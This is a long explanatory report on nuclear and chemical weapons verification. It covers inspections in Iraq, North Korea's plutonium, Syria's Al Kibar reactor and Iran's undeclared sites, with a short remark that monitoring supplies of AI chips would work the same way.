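Inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002. In the first two months, the IAEA and UNMOVIC, the UN body for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, carried out more than 350 inspections and found no such weapons, according to the Sanctions and Security Research Program (2020). UNMOVIC did detect a violation when it found that one type of Iraqi missile exceeded the permitted 150 km range, and Iraq destroyed about 70 of these missiles under its supervision.

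On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix at the IAEA, told the Security Council that 247 inspections at 147 sites had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. He asked for more time to finish the work. The invasion began on 20 March. More than 100,000 people died in the war and the years of violence that followed.

After the invasion, more than 1,200 American and British experts in the Iraq Survey Group searched the country with unrestricted access. Kay, who had been held in the Baghdad car park in 1991, led the group at first. In January 2004 he concluded that "we were almost all wrong", the Los Angeles Times (2004) reported. His successor, Charles Duelfer, found that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles and ended its nuclear programme after the 1991 war, according to Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* (2004).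 Saddam still hoped to have such weapons again. American troops later found several thousand chemical munitions left over from before 1991, but no sign of new production.

### Why analysts mistook absence for concealment

Analysts had good reasons to distrust Iraq. In 1991 it had repeatedly presented false declarations as complete, and intelligence agencies had been embarrassed by how much they had missed. In 1992 Davis and Kay suspected that Iraq still had a secret centrifuge plant, because it had imported better materials than the centrifuges it handed over needed, but no such plant turned up.

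In summer 1991 Iraq also secretly destroyed weapons, equipment and documents without inspectors present. It wanted to hide what it had owned, but this left it with no reliable way to prove later that the weapons were gone. By March 2003 UNMOVIC had 29 groups of unresolved questions about missiles, munitions, and chemical and biological weapons. The rules placed the burden of proof on Iraq, so a missing record counted against it, even though it could mean a hidden weapon, a destroyed one or poor bookkeeping.

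Saddam had a motive to leave some doubt about whether he had disarmed. According to the Iraq Survey Group's findings, quoted in Emptywheel's *The Iraq Survey Group Leads Its Witness Saddam Hussein* (2009), he believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in the 1980s and deterred the Americans from marching on Baghdad in 1991. He needed the UN to believe he had disarmed so that it would lift sanctions, but he did not want Iran to be sure he was defenceless.

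The four years without inspections contributed to the false alarm. According to PBS NewsHour's *Iraq Report Shows Saddam Had No WMD* (2004), Duelfer blamed the analysts' mistakes partly on a lack of "ground truth", because the United States had few sources in Iraq. Baute adds that satellite images and defectors' stories raised alarms that inspectors could often have resolved with a visit.

Once analysts assumed that Iraq was skilled at hiding weapons, inspections that found nothing did little to change their minds. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that a country has a secret programme, and inspectors then find no sign of one. If she thinks the inspectors would have found a programme nine times out of ten, her estimate should fall to 29%. If she thinks they would have found it only three times out of ten, it should fall to 74%. If she thinks the country could always fool them, her estimate should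 stay at 80%, however many sites the inspectors visit.

An empty site sometimes deserves suspicion. At the military base in June 1991, inspectors had photographed the crates before the Iraqis moved them. In 2003 analysts had no comparable evidence that there had been anything to move.

### Misses and false alarms

A verification system can fail by missing a violation or by raising a false alarm. Requiring less evidence to report a violation reduces the number missed but usually increases false alarms. The invented figures below show how different rules might perform on 100 suspicious sites, five of which hide forbidden work.

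| Rule | Violations found | Innocent sites accused | Share of accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuse only on strong evidence from afar | 2 of 5 | 1 of 95 | 67% |
| Accuse on any suspicion | 5 of 5 | 38 of 95 | 12% |
| Visit every site, then require strong evidence | 4 of 5 | 1 of 95 | 80% |

Safeguards inspectors in the 1980s rarely raised false alarms about secret sites because they hardly looked for such sites. In 2002, analysts treated weak clues as strong ones. Inspections can reduce both missed programmes and false alarms, because investigators can use them to confirm or dismiss a suspicion.

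Dismissing a suspicion helps only if governments accept the result. A state can make acceptance more likely by destroying forbidden items in front of inspectors and keeping records, which Iraq failed to do in 1991.

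## North Korea's plutonium and the reactor in Syria

In 1992, a year after inspectors uncovered Iraq's bomb programme, the IAEA found that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted. The first signs appeared about two months after inspections began, mainly in dust and waste from a plant that North Korea had opened to the agency. Inspectors had no such access in Syria, and they learned about a nearly finished reactor at Al Kibar only after Israel bombed it.

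### A declaration of 100 grams

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, under pressure from Moscow, but its safeguards agreement did not take effect until April 1992. By then North Korea had been running a small reactor for six years at Yongbyon, about 100 km north of Pyongyang. American intelligence had spotted the reactor during construction, and in 1989 newspapers reported that a long, narrow building nearby might be a plant for extracting plutonium.

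Plutonium forms in a reactor when uranium in the fuel absorbs neutrons. To use it in a bomb, a country has to dissolve the spent fuel and separate the plutonium chemically, which is called reprocessing. According to *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright 1994), North Korea declared in May 1992 that it had reprocessed a few damaged fuel rods from the reactor in a single operation in 1990 and obtained about 100 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb.

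The inspectors took samples of the declared plutonium and the radioactive waste. They also wiped the insides of the glove boxes, which are sealed cabinets where workers handle purified plutonium. They sent the samples and wipes to laboratories in Europe and the United States.

### How americium dates a separation

Reactor plutonium is a mixture of isotopes, which are forms of the same element with different weights. One of them, plutonium-241, gradually turns into another element, americium-241, and half of it is gone after about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes nearly all the americium, so newly separated plutonium starts with almost none. The americium then builds up at a known rate. After t years:

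americium-241 ÷ remaining plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.3) − 1

| Year of separation | Age of the plutonium in 1992 | Americium-241 atoms per 100 of plutonium-241 |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 1 year | 5 |
| 1990 | 2 years | 10 |
| 1989 | 3 years | 16 |

The ratio doesn't depend on the amount of plutonium, so a little dust is enough to date it. If North Korea had reprocessed fuel only in 1990, all the dust should have been about two years old, but the samples pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

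The method can make a sample look older than it is if workers fail to remove all the americium or if new plutonium mixes with old. These errors might explain the apparent date of 1989, but they would not explain the traces from 1991, which seemed younger than the only declared operation.

The plutonium isotopes provided a second check. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more plutonium-240 it contains, and reprocessing doesn't change the proportions. Waste and plutonium from the same fuel rods should match, but North Korea's didn't. The IAEA's Hans Blix compared them to "two gloves which don't match" in a briefing to the UN Security Council published by the IAEA (1993). He concluded that there should be undeclared plutonium to match the waste and undeclared waste to match the plutonium.

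North Korea answered that old waste from a small experiment in 1975 had mixed with the new waste. Some American and IAEA officials thought its explanations might account for a few of the discrepancies, but not for the measurements from the glove boxes.

The samples could not show how much plutonium was missing. It might be a few tens of grams if the extra fuel came from a small research reactor, or several kilograms if the fuel came from the Yongbyon reactor. Albright put the possible total at 6 to 13 kg, enough for one or two bombs, but he warned that such estimates might be high because nobody wanted to be caught underestimating.

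### The buried waste sites

The missing waste could help to show how much plutonium North Korea had separated, and it was harder to hide than the plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium take up no more space than a fist, but Blix said that reprocessing leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste for each kilogram. At that rate, separating 6 to 13 kg would leave 1,200 to 2,600 cubic metres.

According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), North Korea's foreign minister promised in May 1992 that the IAEA could "see anything it likes", even undeclared facilities. That September, inspectors visited a building near the reprocessing plant and saw a single storey containing military equipment. The United States then gave the IAEA satellite pictures taken over several years. The early pictures showed a two-storey building, with trenches, possibly for pipes, leading to it from the plant. The later ones showed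 earth covering the lower storey, which meant the inspectors had seen only the upper one.

Other pictures showed an outdoor site with the pattern of round and square holes typical of waste stores at Soviet-supplied research reactors. Inspectors knew of a similar site at Tuwaitha in Iraq. North Korea had covered its site with earth and planted trees and shrubs on top.

The IAEA first asked informally to return and take samples. When that failed, Blix formally requested a special inspection of both sites on 9 February 1993, the first time the agency had used this power to seek access to an undeclared site. North Korea said the sites were military and objected that the agency was using information from a third party, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). Later that month, Blix showed the pictures to the agency's board in a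 closed session, and the board endorsed his request without a vote.

The laboratory results made the pictures more persuasive because they gave the IAEA its own evidence that waste was missing, and the pictures suggested where it might be. Without those results, the pictures would have been only one government's intelligence about buildings whose contents nobody had seen.

### From a finding to a bomb

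On 12 March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA's board found it in non-compliance on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council. In May the council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty, and China abstained. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect, but still kept the inspectors out of the two sites.

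In spring 1994, North Korea unloaded the reactor's fuel, and the agency lost its other means of measuring the missing plutonium. Inspectors had wanted to choose a few hundred rods from known positions and measure how long each had been in use. If the rods had been there since 1986, as North Korea claimed, it could not have reprocessed much fuel. If they were newer, an earlier load was missing. North Korea refused to let inspectors choose the rods. It emptied the reactor much faster than they expected and mixed up the rods, so inspectors could no longer tell which position each had come from. Albright estimated that this fuel contained about 25 kg of plutonium, enough for four or five bombs.

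The United States sought sanctions, but China and Japan resisted. Former President Jimmy Carter feared that sanctions could lead to war and went to Pyongyang to restart negotiations. In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea promised to freeze its reactor and reprocessing plant under IAEA monitoring. In return, the United States promised to arrange for two power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material, and to supply fuel oil in the meantime. North Korea did not have to account fully for its past nuclear activities until much of the work on the new reactors was complete, and the work never got that far. Inspectors have still not seen the two waste sites.

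The agreement collapsed in late 2002 in a dispute over uranium enrichment. North Korea disabled the IAEA's seals and cameras, expelled the agency's inspectors and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, 13 years after the finding of non-compliance. According to Daily Sabah's *North Korea expanding ability to build nuclear weapons*, the IAEA's current head, Rafael Grossi, puts North Korea's arsenal at "a few dozen warheads".

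Detection worked well once inspectors had access, though perhaps too late to prevent North Korea from getting enough plutonium for a first bomb. Enforcement eventually failed, but for eight years the freeze kept North Korea from reprocessing the 1994 fuel, and the country never finished two larger reactors that would have increased its plutonium production more than tenfold. The United States and its allies accepted a freeze partly because a war could have devastated Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery. Better evidence about the missing plutonium would not have removed that threat.

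### The enrichment programme

Enriching uranium gave North Korea a second, much less visible route to a bomb. A centrifuge plant needs no reactor and produces none of the highly radioactive waste that comes from reprocessing. From above, it can look like any other large industrial building.

In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of running a secret uranium enrichment programme, partly because of what it had been buying abroad. The accusation came months before the invasion of Iraq, where similar claims proved false. By 2007 American intelligence had only moderate confidence that the programme was continuing. North Korea denied having one until 2009. In November 2010 it showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and his colleagues a modern hall at Yongbyon with what its engineers said were 2,000 centrifuges. Foreign governments had known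 about the programme in outline, but they had not publicly identified this plant before North Korea showed it.

Outside analysts also disagreed for years about whether Kangson, a site near Pyongyang, was an enrichment plant or a factory for centrifuge parts. The IAEA now treats it as an enrichment plant. In its latest report, dated 28 August 2026, the agency said that Kangson's expanded annex was operating and that Yongbyon had a second enrichment plant, which could hold up to 28 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges. The IAEA has had no inspectors in the country since 2009 and relied on satellite images and published material, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says* (2026).

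The new plant at Yongbyon did not stay secret for long. CSIS Beyond Parallel, an American research project on Korea, dates the start of construction to mid-December 2024. Less than six months later, on 9 June 2025, Grossi publicly noted that the building resembled the plant at Kangson. Analysts were already watching Yongbyon and had a known plant to compare the new building with. But they could not see inside until North Korean state media published photographs of a visit by Kim Jong Un in June 2026. According to The Star's *New nuclear facilities emerge* (2026), the IAEA matched the interior to the building at Yongbyon, and the photographs appeared to show centrifuges on both floors.

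Nobody outside North Korea knows how much enriched uranium it has made, and it may have enrichment plants that outsiders haven't found. VERTIC, a British organisation that studies treaty verification, estimates that the known plants could now produce about 375 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). The IAEA assumes 25 kg per bomb, so that would be enough for about 15 bombs a year. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea’s Yongbyon Site* (2025) estimates that the 2025 reprocessing campaign yielded 4 to 6 kg of plutonium, less than the 8 kg the IAEA allows for one bomb. Uranium enrichment, which was harder to detect than plutonium production, has probably become North Korea's main source of bomb material.

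### The disguised reactor at Al Kibar

Syria belonged to the NPT and had a safeguards agreement, but it never told the IAEA about the reactor it was building at Al Kibar, in the eastern province of Deir ez-Zor. The reactor's design resembled that of the one at Yongbyon, and American intelligence concluded that North Korea had helped to build it. The builders hid the distinctive shape of a reactor hall behind plain outer walls and a flat roof. They buried much of the cooling system, which drew water from the Euphrates.

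American analysts had noticed the building in satellite pictures by 2005 but could not tell what it was. In 2007 Israel obtained photographs taken inside it, reportedly from a Syrian official's computer. They showed a reactor like Yongbyon's, and one showed a North Korean nuclear official with the head of Syria's atomic energy commission. Analysts could then use the photographs to interpret the satellite pictures.

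The United States was confident that the building was a reactor, but much less sure that Syria had a weapons programme, because it had found no reprocessing plant. President George W. Bush therefore declined to bomb the reactor. Israel destroyed it on 6 September 2007. The reactor was almost complete but had not started operating, so it had made no plutonium. Yongbyon's reactor, by contrast, had been running for six years before inspectors saw it.

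The IAEA did not receive the American evidence until April 2008, more than seven months after the strike. By then, Syria had cleared the wreckage and put up a new building. It allowed inspectors one visit that June, and their samples contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria had declared no such material there and blamed Israeli missiles. The IAEA thought this unlikely because the particles did not look like uranium from munitions, which usually contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium.

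Syria maintained that the site had been an ordinary military base and refused further visits. According to NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, the IAEA judged in May 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor. The agency's board found Syria in non-compliance the next month, with China and Russia voting against. The Security Council took no action.

Israel kept its discovery secret, which preserved the surprise of its attack but gave Syria time to remove evidence. In 1992 the United States had shared its pictures of the suspected North Korean sites while they were still standing. North Korea nevertheless kept its plutonium, while Syria lost its reactor. Israel could bomb Al Kibar without much fear of a wider war, but bombing Yongbyon would have risked one.

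### What Syria's new government disclosed

Bashar al-Assad's government began to cooperate with inspectors before rebels overthrew it in December 2024. That year it let them take samples at three places connected with Al Kibar, and one set contained many particles of processed uranium. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025), the new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, then gave the IAEA unrestricted access.

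On 17 July 2026 Syria told the IAEA about another undeclared site, where inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe into Syria's Past* (2026) reports that 55 tonnes were in fuel rods. Yongbyon's reactor holds about 50 tonnes, so Syria may have made enough fuel for a first load. The metal would fill less than four cubic metres, which helps explain how it stayed hidden from inspectors for 19 years after the bombing. Israel may have known more, since Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites Israeli officials who said their country had watched a store of material from the reactor project, known as Site 99, for about two years.

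The IAEA's report of 1 September confirmed that Syria had built a reactor and a plant to make its fuel. Excavation at Al Kibar had uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor. The agency also connected one location with "planned reprocessing activities", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). Until then, the apparent lack of any reprocessing plant had been the main reason to doubt that Syria wanted a bomb.

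The board ended the case on 9 September. Grossi said the reactor could have produced bomb material very efficiently, but that the old government's intentions "cannot be judged" (Murphy, 2026, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*). His caution is proper for an inspector who has no weapons plan or bomb design as evidence. But a weapons programme is by far the most likely explanation, because Syria had hidden a reactor well suited to making plutonium and had planned to extract the plutonium.

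## Iran's undeclared nuclear sites

Inspectors learned about Syria's reactor only after it was destroyed. In Iran they spent more than 20 years following up leads, and for five of those years they also monitored the workshops that made the country's centrifuges. Iran joined the NPT in 1970 and denies that it ever wanted a bomb.

| Site | Work began | Known to foreign governments | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
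| Natanz: uranium enrichment | About 2001 | Probably by mid-2002 | August 2002 |
| Arak: heavy water | Late 1990s | Probably by mid-2002 | August 2002 |
| Fordow: uranium enrichment | Between 2002 and 2004 | Several years before 2009 | September 2009 |
| Lavisan-Shian: weapons research | About 1989 | Unclear | 2004 |
| Varamin: uranium processing | 1997 | Probably 2018 | 2020 |
| Marivan: explosive tests | By 2003 | Probably 2018 | 2019 |
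| Turquzabad: storage | 2009 | By 2018 | September 2018 |

The dates in the third column are the least certain, because governments rarely reveal when they discovered a site.

### Natanz and Arak

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group that wants to overthrow the government, told reporters in Washington about two secret sites. The group thought the site at Natanz would make reactor fuel. That December the Institute for Science and International Security used satellite images to identify it as a centrifuge plant with large underground halls. The other site, near Arak, was to produce heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium and make plutonium well suited to bombs.

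American intelligence was reportedly already watching Natanz, and the exiles may have got their information from a government. Their later claims were less reliable. In 2015 they said Iran had a secret enrichment plant in Tehran, but independent analysts found the evidence unconvincing.

Building Natanz in secret was probably legal. Iran's arrangement with the IAEA required it to describe a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, and none had arrived yet. The rule didn't apply to heavy water plants, which don't count as nuclear facilities. But Iran had broken its duty to declare nuclear material. It had imported about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium from China in 1991, the year before China joined the NPT, without telling the agency.

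The exposure came while there was still time to respond. Inspectors first visited Natanz in February 2003, and Iran did not run a full group of centrifuges there until 2006.

### Particles and purchase records

Iran at first claimed to have developed its centrifuges alone and never tested them with uranium. Inspectors doubted that any country would build halls for tens of thousands of centrifuges without testing a few first. They asked to take swabs at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran. Iran put them off for months and renovated the building before letting them take samples in August 2003. The swabs still picked up enriched uranium. Inspectors also noticed that 1.9 kg of uranium gas Iran had imported was missing, which Iran blamed on leaking valves. In October 2003 Iran admitted that it had used the gas to test centrifuges at Kalaye.

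Some particles from Kalaye and Natanz were highly enriched uranium, which Iran said it had never made. Iran said the particles had come in on used centrifuge parts it had bought abroad. The parts had come from Pakistan through Abdul Qadeer Khan's network, so inspectors could test this explanation by examining other Pakistani parts. In 2005 Pakistan gave the IAEA some old centrifuge parts, and the particles on them matched most of the highly enriched uranium found in Iran.

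The most worrying evidence of bomb material was therefore mostly a false alarm. But Iran's true explanation for the particles disproved its claim to have developed the centrifuges without outside help.

Purchase records also exposed an omission in what Iran called a full account of its nuclear past, which it gave the IAEA in October 2003. Investigators then learned from Libya's disclosures that Khan's network had been selling designs for a more advanced centrifuge, the P-2. When the agency asked about it, Iran acknowledged having had the drawings since the mid-1990s. It later admitted that it had bought magnets for the machine abroad and asked a European middleman about buying 4,000 more. This was hard to reconcile with the small research project Iran had described.

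The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006, according to Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution*. The council ordered Iran to halt enrichment and imposed sanctions when Iran refused.

### Fordow and the rule on new sites

On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA in a short letter that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later Barack Obama and the leaders of Britain and France announced that the plant was inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Their intelligence services had watched it for several years, and Iran had probably realised that they knew. The governments had waited to go public partly because a tunnel can have many uses, and they wanted to be sure what this one was for.

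Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, far too few to fuel a power station but enough to turn low-enriched uranium from Natanz into roughly one bomb's worth of material a year.

Iran argued that it had reported Fordow early, because no nuclear material would arrive for well over 180 days. But the 180-day deadline came from an old rule. Under a newer one, known as modified Code 3.1, a state must report a plant as soon as it decides to build it. Iran had accepted the newer rule in February 2003, after the exposure of Natanz. In March 2007 it announced that it was going back to the old rule, saying its parliament had never ratified the change. It said work at Fordow began later that year.

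The IAEA replied that a state cannot change or suspend such an arrangement on its own. This is the stronger argument, because a rule on early notice would be useless if a state could drop it just before starting a secret plant. Iran's defence also fails on its own terms if it chose the Fordow site before March 2007. The IAEA had satellite images of construction there between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, add that Fordow began as part of Iran's nuclear weapons programme and was meant to make weapons-grade uranium.

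Inspectors entered Fordow in October 2009, before Iran had installed any centrifuges. The plant's exposure put it under safeguards but did not close it, and Iran later produced highly enriched uranium there under IAEA monitoring.

Iran resumed applying the newer rule under the 2015 nuclear deal, then stopped on 23 February 2021. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran is the only state with significant nuclear activities and a full safeguards agreement that does not apply the rule. It has announced several new reactors without giving inspectors their early designs.

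### The stolen archive and the older sites

In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took about half a tonne of documents and discs. The files described the Amad Plan, Iran's secret project to build nuclear weapons, which it had formally ended in 2003. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, presented the archive that April. In September he told the UN about another warehouse, in Tehran's Turquzabad district, which he said held nuclear equipment.

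Iran called the archive a fabrication. Israel was Iran's enemy and had an obvious interest in the accusation, so the IAEA needed its own evidence. In 2019 it asked Iran about four undeclared sites, and it sampled three of them in 2019 and 2020. It found man-made uranium particles at all three (IAEA, 2025).

- **Varamin** was a pilot plant for turning uranium into the gas that centrifuges use. Iran cleaned it in late 2003 and 2004, but inspectors still found particles there about 16 years later.
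- **Marivan** was an outdoor test site. The IAEA believes that in 2003 Iran carried out four tests there of full-scale hemispheres of explosives, of the kind that would squeeze the core of a bomb. After the agency asked to visit in 2019, Iran demolished buildings there. Inspectors took samples in August 2020 but could not enter the control bunker, which Iran later demolished too.
- **Turquzabad** was an open-air store for shipping containers, some of them from Varamin. Satellite images show containers arriving and leaving from 2010 to 2018. Iran cleared the site before inspectors arrived in 2019.
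- **Lavisan-Shian** was a headquarters of the weapons programme. Iran razed it in late 2003 and early 2004 and refused to let inspectors examine the rubble. The clearance was so thorough that sampling could not show what had happened there.

The IAEA relied on other evidence to conclude that in 2003 Iran had used uranium metal at Lavisan-Shian to make small neutron sources, which start the chain reaction in a bomb. A neutron-detector housing developed at the site was identical to one used in an explosive test at Marivan, which linked the two sites.

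The agency traced the metal to experiments at a declared laboratory in Tehran. Iran had said that the uranium from these experiments went to a processing plant at Isfahan, but when inspectors measured it in 2022, they found less than Iran had declared. Iran submitted new figures in 2024, but the U.S. State Department notes that measurement errors could not explain a discrepancy of about 30 kg. The discrepancy mattered because some of the uranium may have gone into the neutron sources, although that much natural uranium is far too little for a bomb.

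Iran denies that any nuclear work or storage took place at Turquzabad. In its reply to the IAEA, it blamed sabotage for the contamination at the sites. Sabotage is conceivable, since Israeli agents had operated in Tehran, but it would not explain why the containers were moved or why Iran hurried to clear the sites before inspectors came. The samples included uranium enriched to as much as 19%, and the IAEA had no assessment of where it came from, according to Iran International.

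In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that three of the sites belonged to "an undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s, according to Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025). The evidence for this past programme is strong, but it does not show that Iran was building a bomb in 2025. The State Department assessed in April 2025 that Iran was not building one.

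The IAEA also found that Iran had obtained some of the agency's confidential documents. According to Albright and colleagues, these included questions that inspectors planned to ask, so Iran could prepare its answers.

### Counting centrifuges under the 2015 deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium gas, and not enrich at Fordow for 15 years. It also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, which gave inspectors access to places Iran had not declared.

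The deal's most original feature was its monitoring of supplies. Centrifuges contain fast-spinning rotor tubes, and some models also need bellows, flexible joints that connect sections of the rotor. Both are hard to make. Iran declared its stock of these parts and the workshops that made them, and for 20 years the IAEA was to monitor production with cameras, seals and visits. Inspectors could then check a simple sum:

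parts at the start + parts made = parts in centrifuges + parts in storage + broken parts

If the right-hand side was smaller, some parts were missing and might be in a secret plant. For 25 years, inspectors were also to track uranium from the mills that process its ore, so that Iran could not easily divert any to such a plant.

Together, these measures meant that a state trying to cheat had to hide four operations: an enrichment hall, a source of uranium, a plant to turn the uranium into gas and a workshop to make centrifuges. If each operation had a 30% chance of being discovered in a year, independently of the others, a state hiding only the hall would have a 70% chance of escaping detection that year, while a state hiding all four would have a 24% chance.

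The agency's regular reports confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits. In 2016 Iran twice slightly exceeded its heavy water limit, then sent the excess abroad. But the monitoring missed old, undeclared equipment from Iran's weapons programme, which Iran kept at Turquzabad until 2018, while inspectors were certifying the limits.

Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored sanctions. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles. He also cited the Israeli archive, but its documents described old weapons work and did not show that Iran had exceeded the deal's limits.

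Iran began breaking the limits in 2019, a year after the United States withdrew. *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021) cites the State Department's view that Iran did so in stages to gain bargaining power. Iran announced these steps, so they were not covert violations, and it could say with some justification that the United States had abandoned the deal first.

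### How inspectors lost track

In February 2021 Iran ended the extra monitoring. For a time it let the IAEA's cameras keep recording in the centrifuge workshops, but it kept the recordings and promised to hand them over if the United States lifted its sanctions. That June an attack on a workshop at Karaj, which Iran blamed on Israel, destroyed one camera and damaged another. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 cameras after the IAEA's board criticised it.

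By then the IAEA had lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where material or equipment has been since inspectors last checked it. Its *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) confirmed this loss for centrifuge production. Inspectors could still count the centrifuges in declared enrichment plants, but not any that Iran had made and put elsewhere.

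On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and sites. China and Russia voted against the resolution. The same day, Iran told the agency about a third major enrichment site, at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit the next day. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The agency cancelled the visit and withdrew its inspectors.

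Iran suspended cooperation by law in early July. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that an agreement signed in Cairo in September 2025 led to some inspections of undamaged sites that autumn. But European governments had the UN's sanctions restored later in September, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement dead on 20 November, when the board passed another resolution. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the war has not formally ended.

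### What the IAEA can account for in late 2026

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when the first attacks began. This would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reports that inspectors should normally check such material every month, but they have not seen Iran's for almost 18 months. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that they have also lost track of about 8,600 kg of less enriched uranium.

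Inspectors have visited only one facility since the renewed attacks, the Bushehr nuclear power station on the Gulf coast. They went there in June and again in September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. They have never seen the new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Weiss (2026) writes in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access* that diplomats suspect the plant is in a tunnel complex there, but that the IAEA does not know its exact location or whether it contains any uranium.

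Satellite images fill only some of the gaps. They have shown vehicles near the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran stored some of its most enriched uranium, but they can't show what the vehicles were carrying. Grossi said in October that there was no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the agency believes more than 200 kg of the uranium enriched to 60% is still at one site. The agency can't confirm this without going there.

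On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Twenty-three members voted in favour, eight abstained, and China, Russia and Niger voted against. China and Russia can veto any action by the council. They and Iran said in a joint statement that the decision had no legal basis, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

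Iran says the bombing has made it impossible to give inspectors safe access to the damaged sites. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that there is no technical obstacle and accuse Iran of "stonewalling" (The Times of Israel, *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections*). Damage may prevent access to some sites, but it does not explain why Iran also keeps inspectors out of most of the 13 facilities that the IAEA says the June 2025 attacks did not affect.

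Fear of another attack better explains Iran's refusal to admit inspectors. Both bombing campaigns followed IAEA findings, and an accurate report on the surviving uranium would reveal its location to Iran's enemies. A deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said inspectors would get no access until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met. He suggested that the real purpose of inspecting the damaged sites was to assess how well American weapons had worked, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. But Iran would also keep inspectors away if it were secretly preparing to build a bomb, so the refusal doesn't establish its motive.

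### Why broken records are hard to rebuild

If inspectors return, they can weigh the uranium Iran shows them but won't easily know whether Iran has more. Some may be under rubble, and Iran could exaggerate how much the bombs destroyed or buried. Centrifuges are a similar problem, because nobody has independently counted those made since early 2021.

If a workshop can make between 200 and 300 centrifuges a month and inspectors can't monitor it for a year, it could have made anywhere from 2,400 to 3,600. If Iran then shows them 2,500, anywhere from none to 1,100 might be missing. After five years, the uncertainty about production alone would be 6,000 centrifuges, twice as many as Fordow was built to hold. Inspectors could narrow the range with factory records, purchases of special steel and carbon fibre, and interviews with staff. But Iran controls most of this evidence, and it has changed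 its account before.

The gaps in the uranium and centrifuge records make each other worse. Uranium enriched to 60% has already had more than 95% of the enrichment work that a bomb needs. By a rough calculation, about 170 of Iran's advanced centrifuges could finish enriching enough of it for one bomb in about a month. They would fit in a much smaller building than Natanz or Fordow. There is no public evidence that Iran has such a plant, but the IAEA cannot rule it out by counting centrifuges.

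Monitoring the supply of key parts can make a secret site much harder to equip, but only while the record is complete. The same would be true of AI chips. Inspectors need to start counting chips before large undeclared stocks exist, and an agreement should treat any interruption as urgent, because each month without monitoring adds to what a state could have hidden. It is also dangerous to leave the only copy of the evidence with the state under inspection. The IAEA had cameras in Iran's workshops after February 2021, but it never got all their recordings.

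## Syria's incomplete chemical weapons declaration

Inspectors never had a complete count of Syria's chemical weapons, whereas they had counted Iran's centrifuges for years before losing track of them. Bashar al-Assad's government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but it kept part of its programme and went on using chemical weapons. Since Assad fell in December 2024, inspectors have been able to check what is there against what they had suspected for a decade.

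### The 2013 deal

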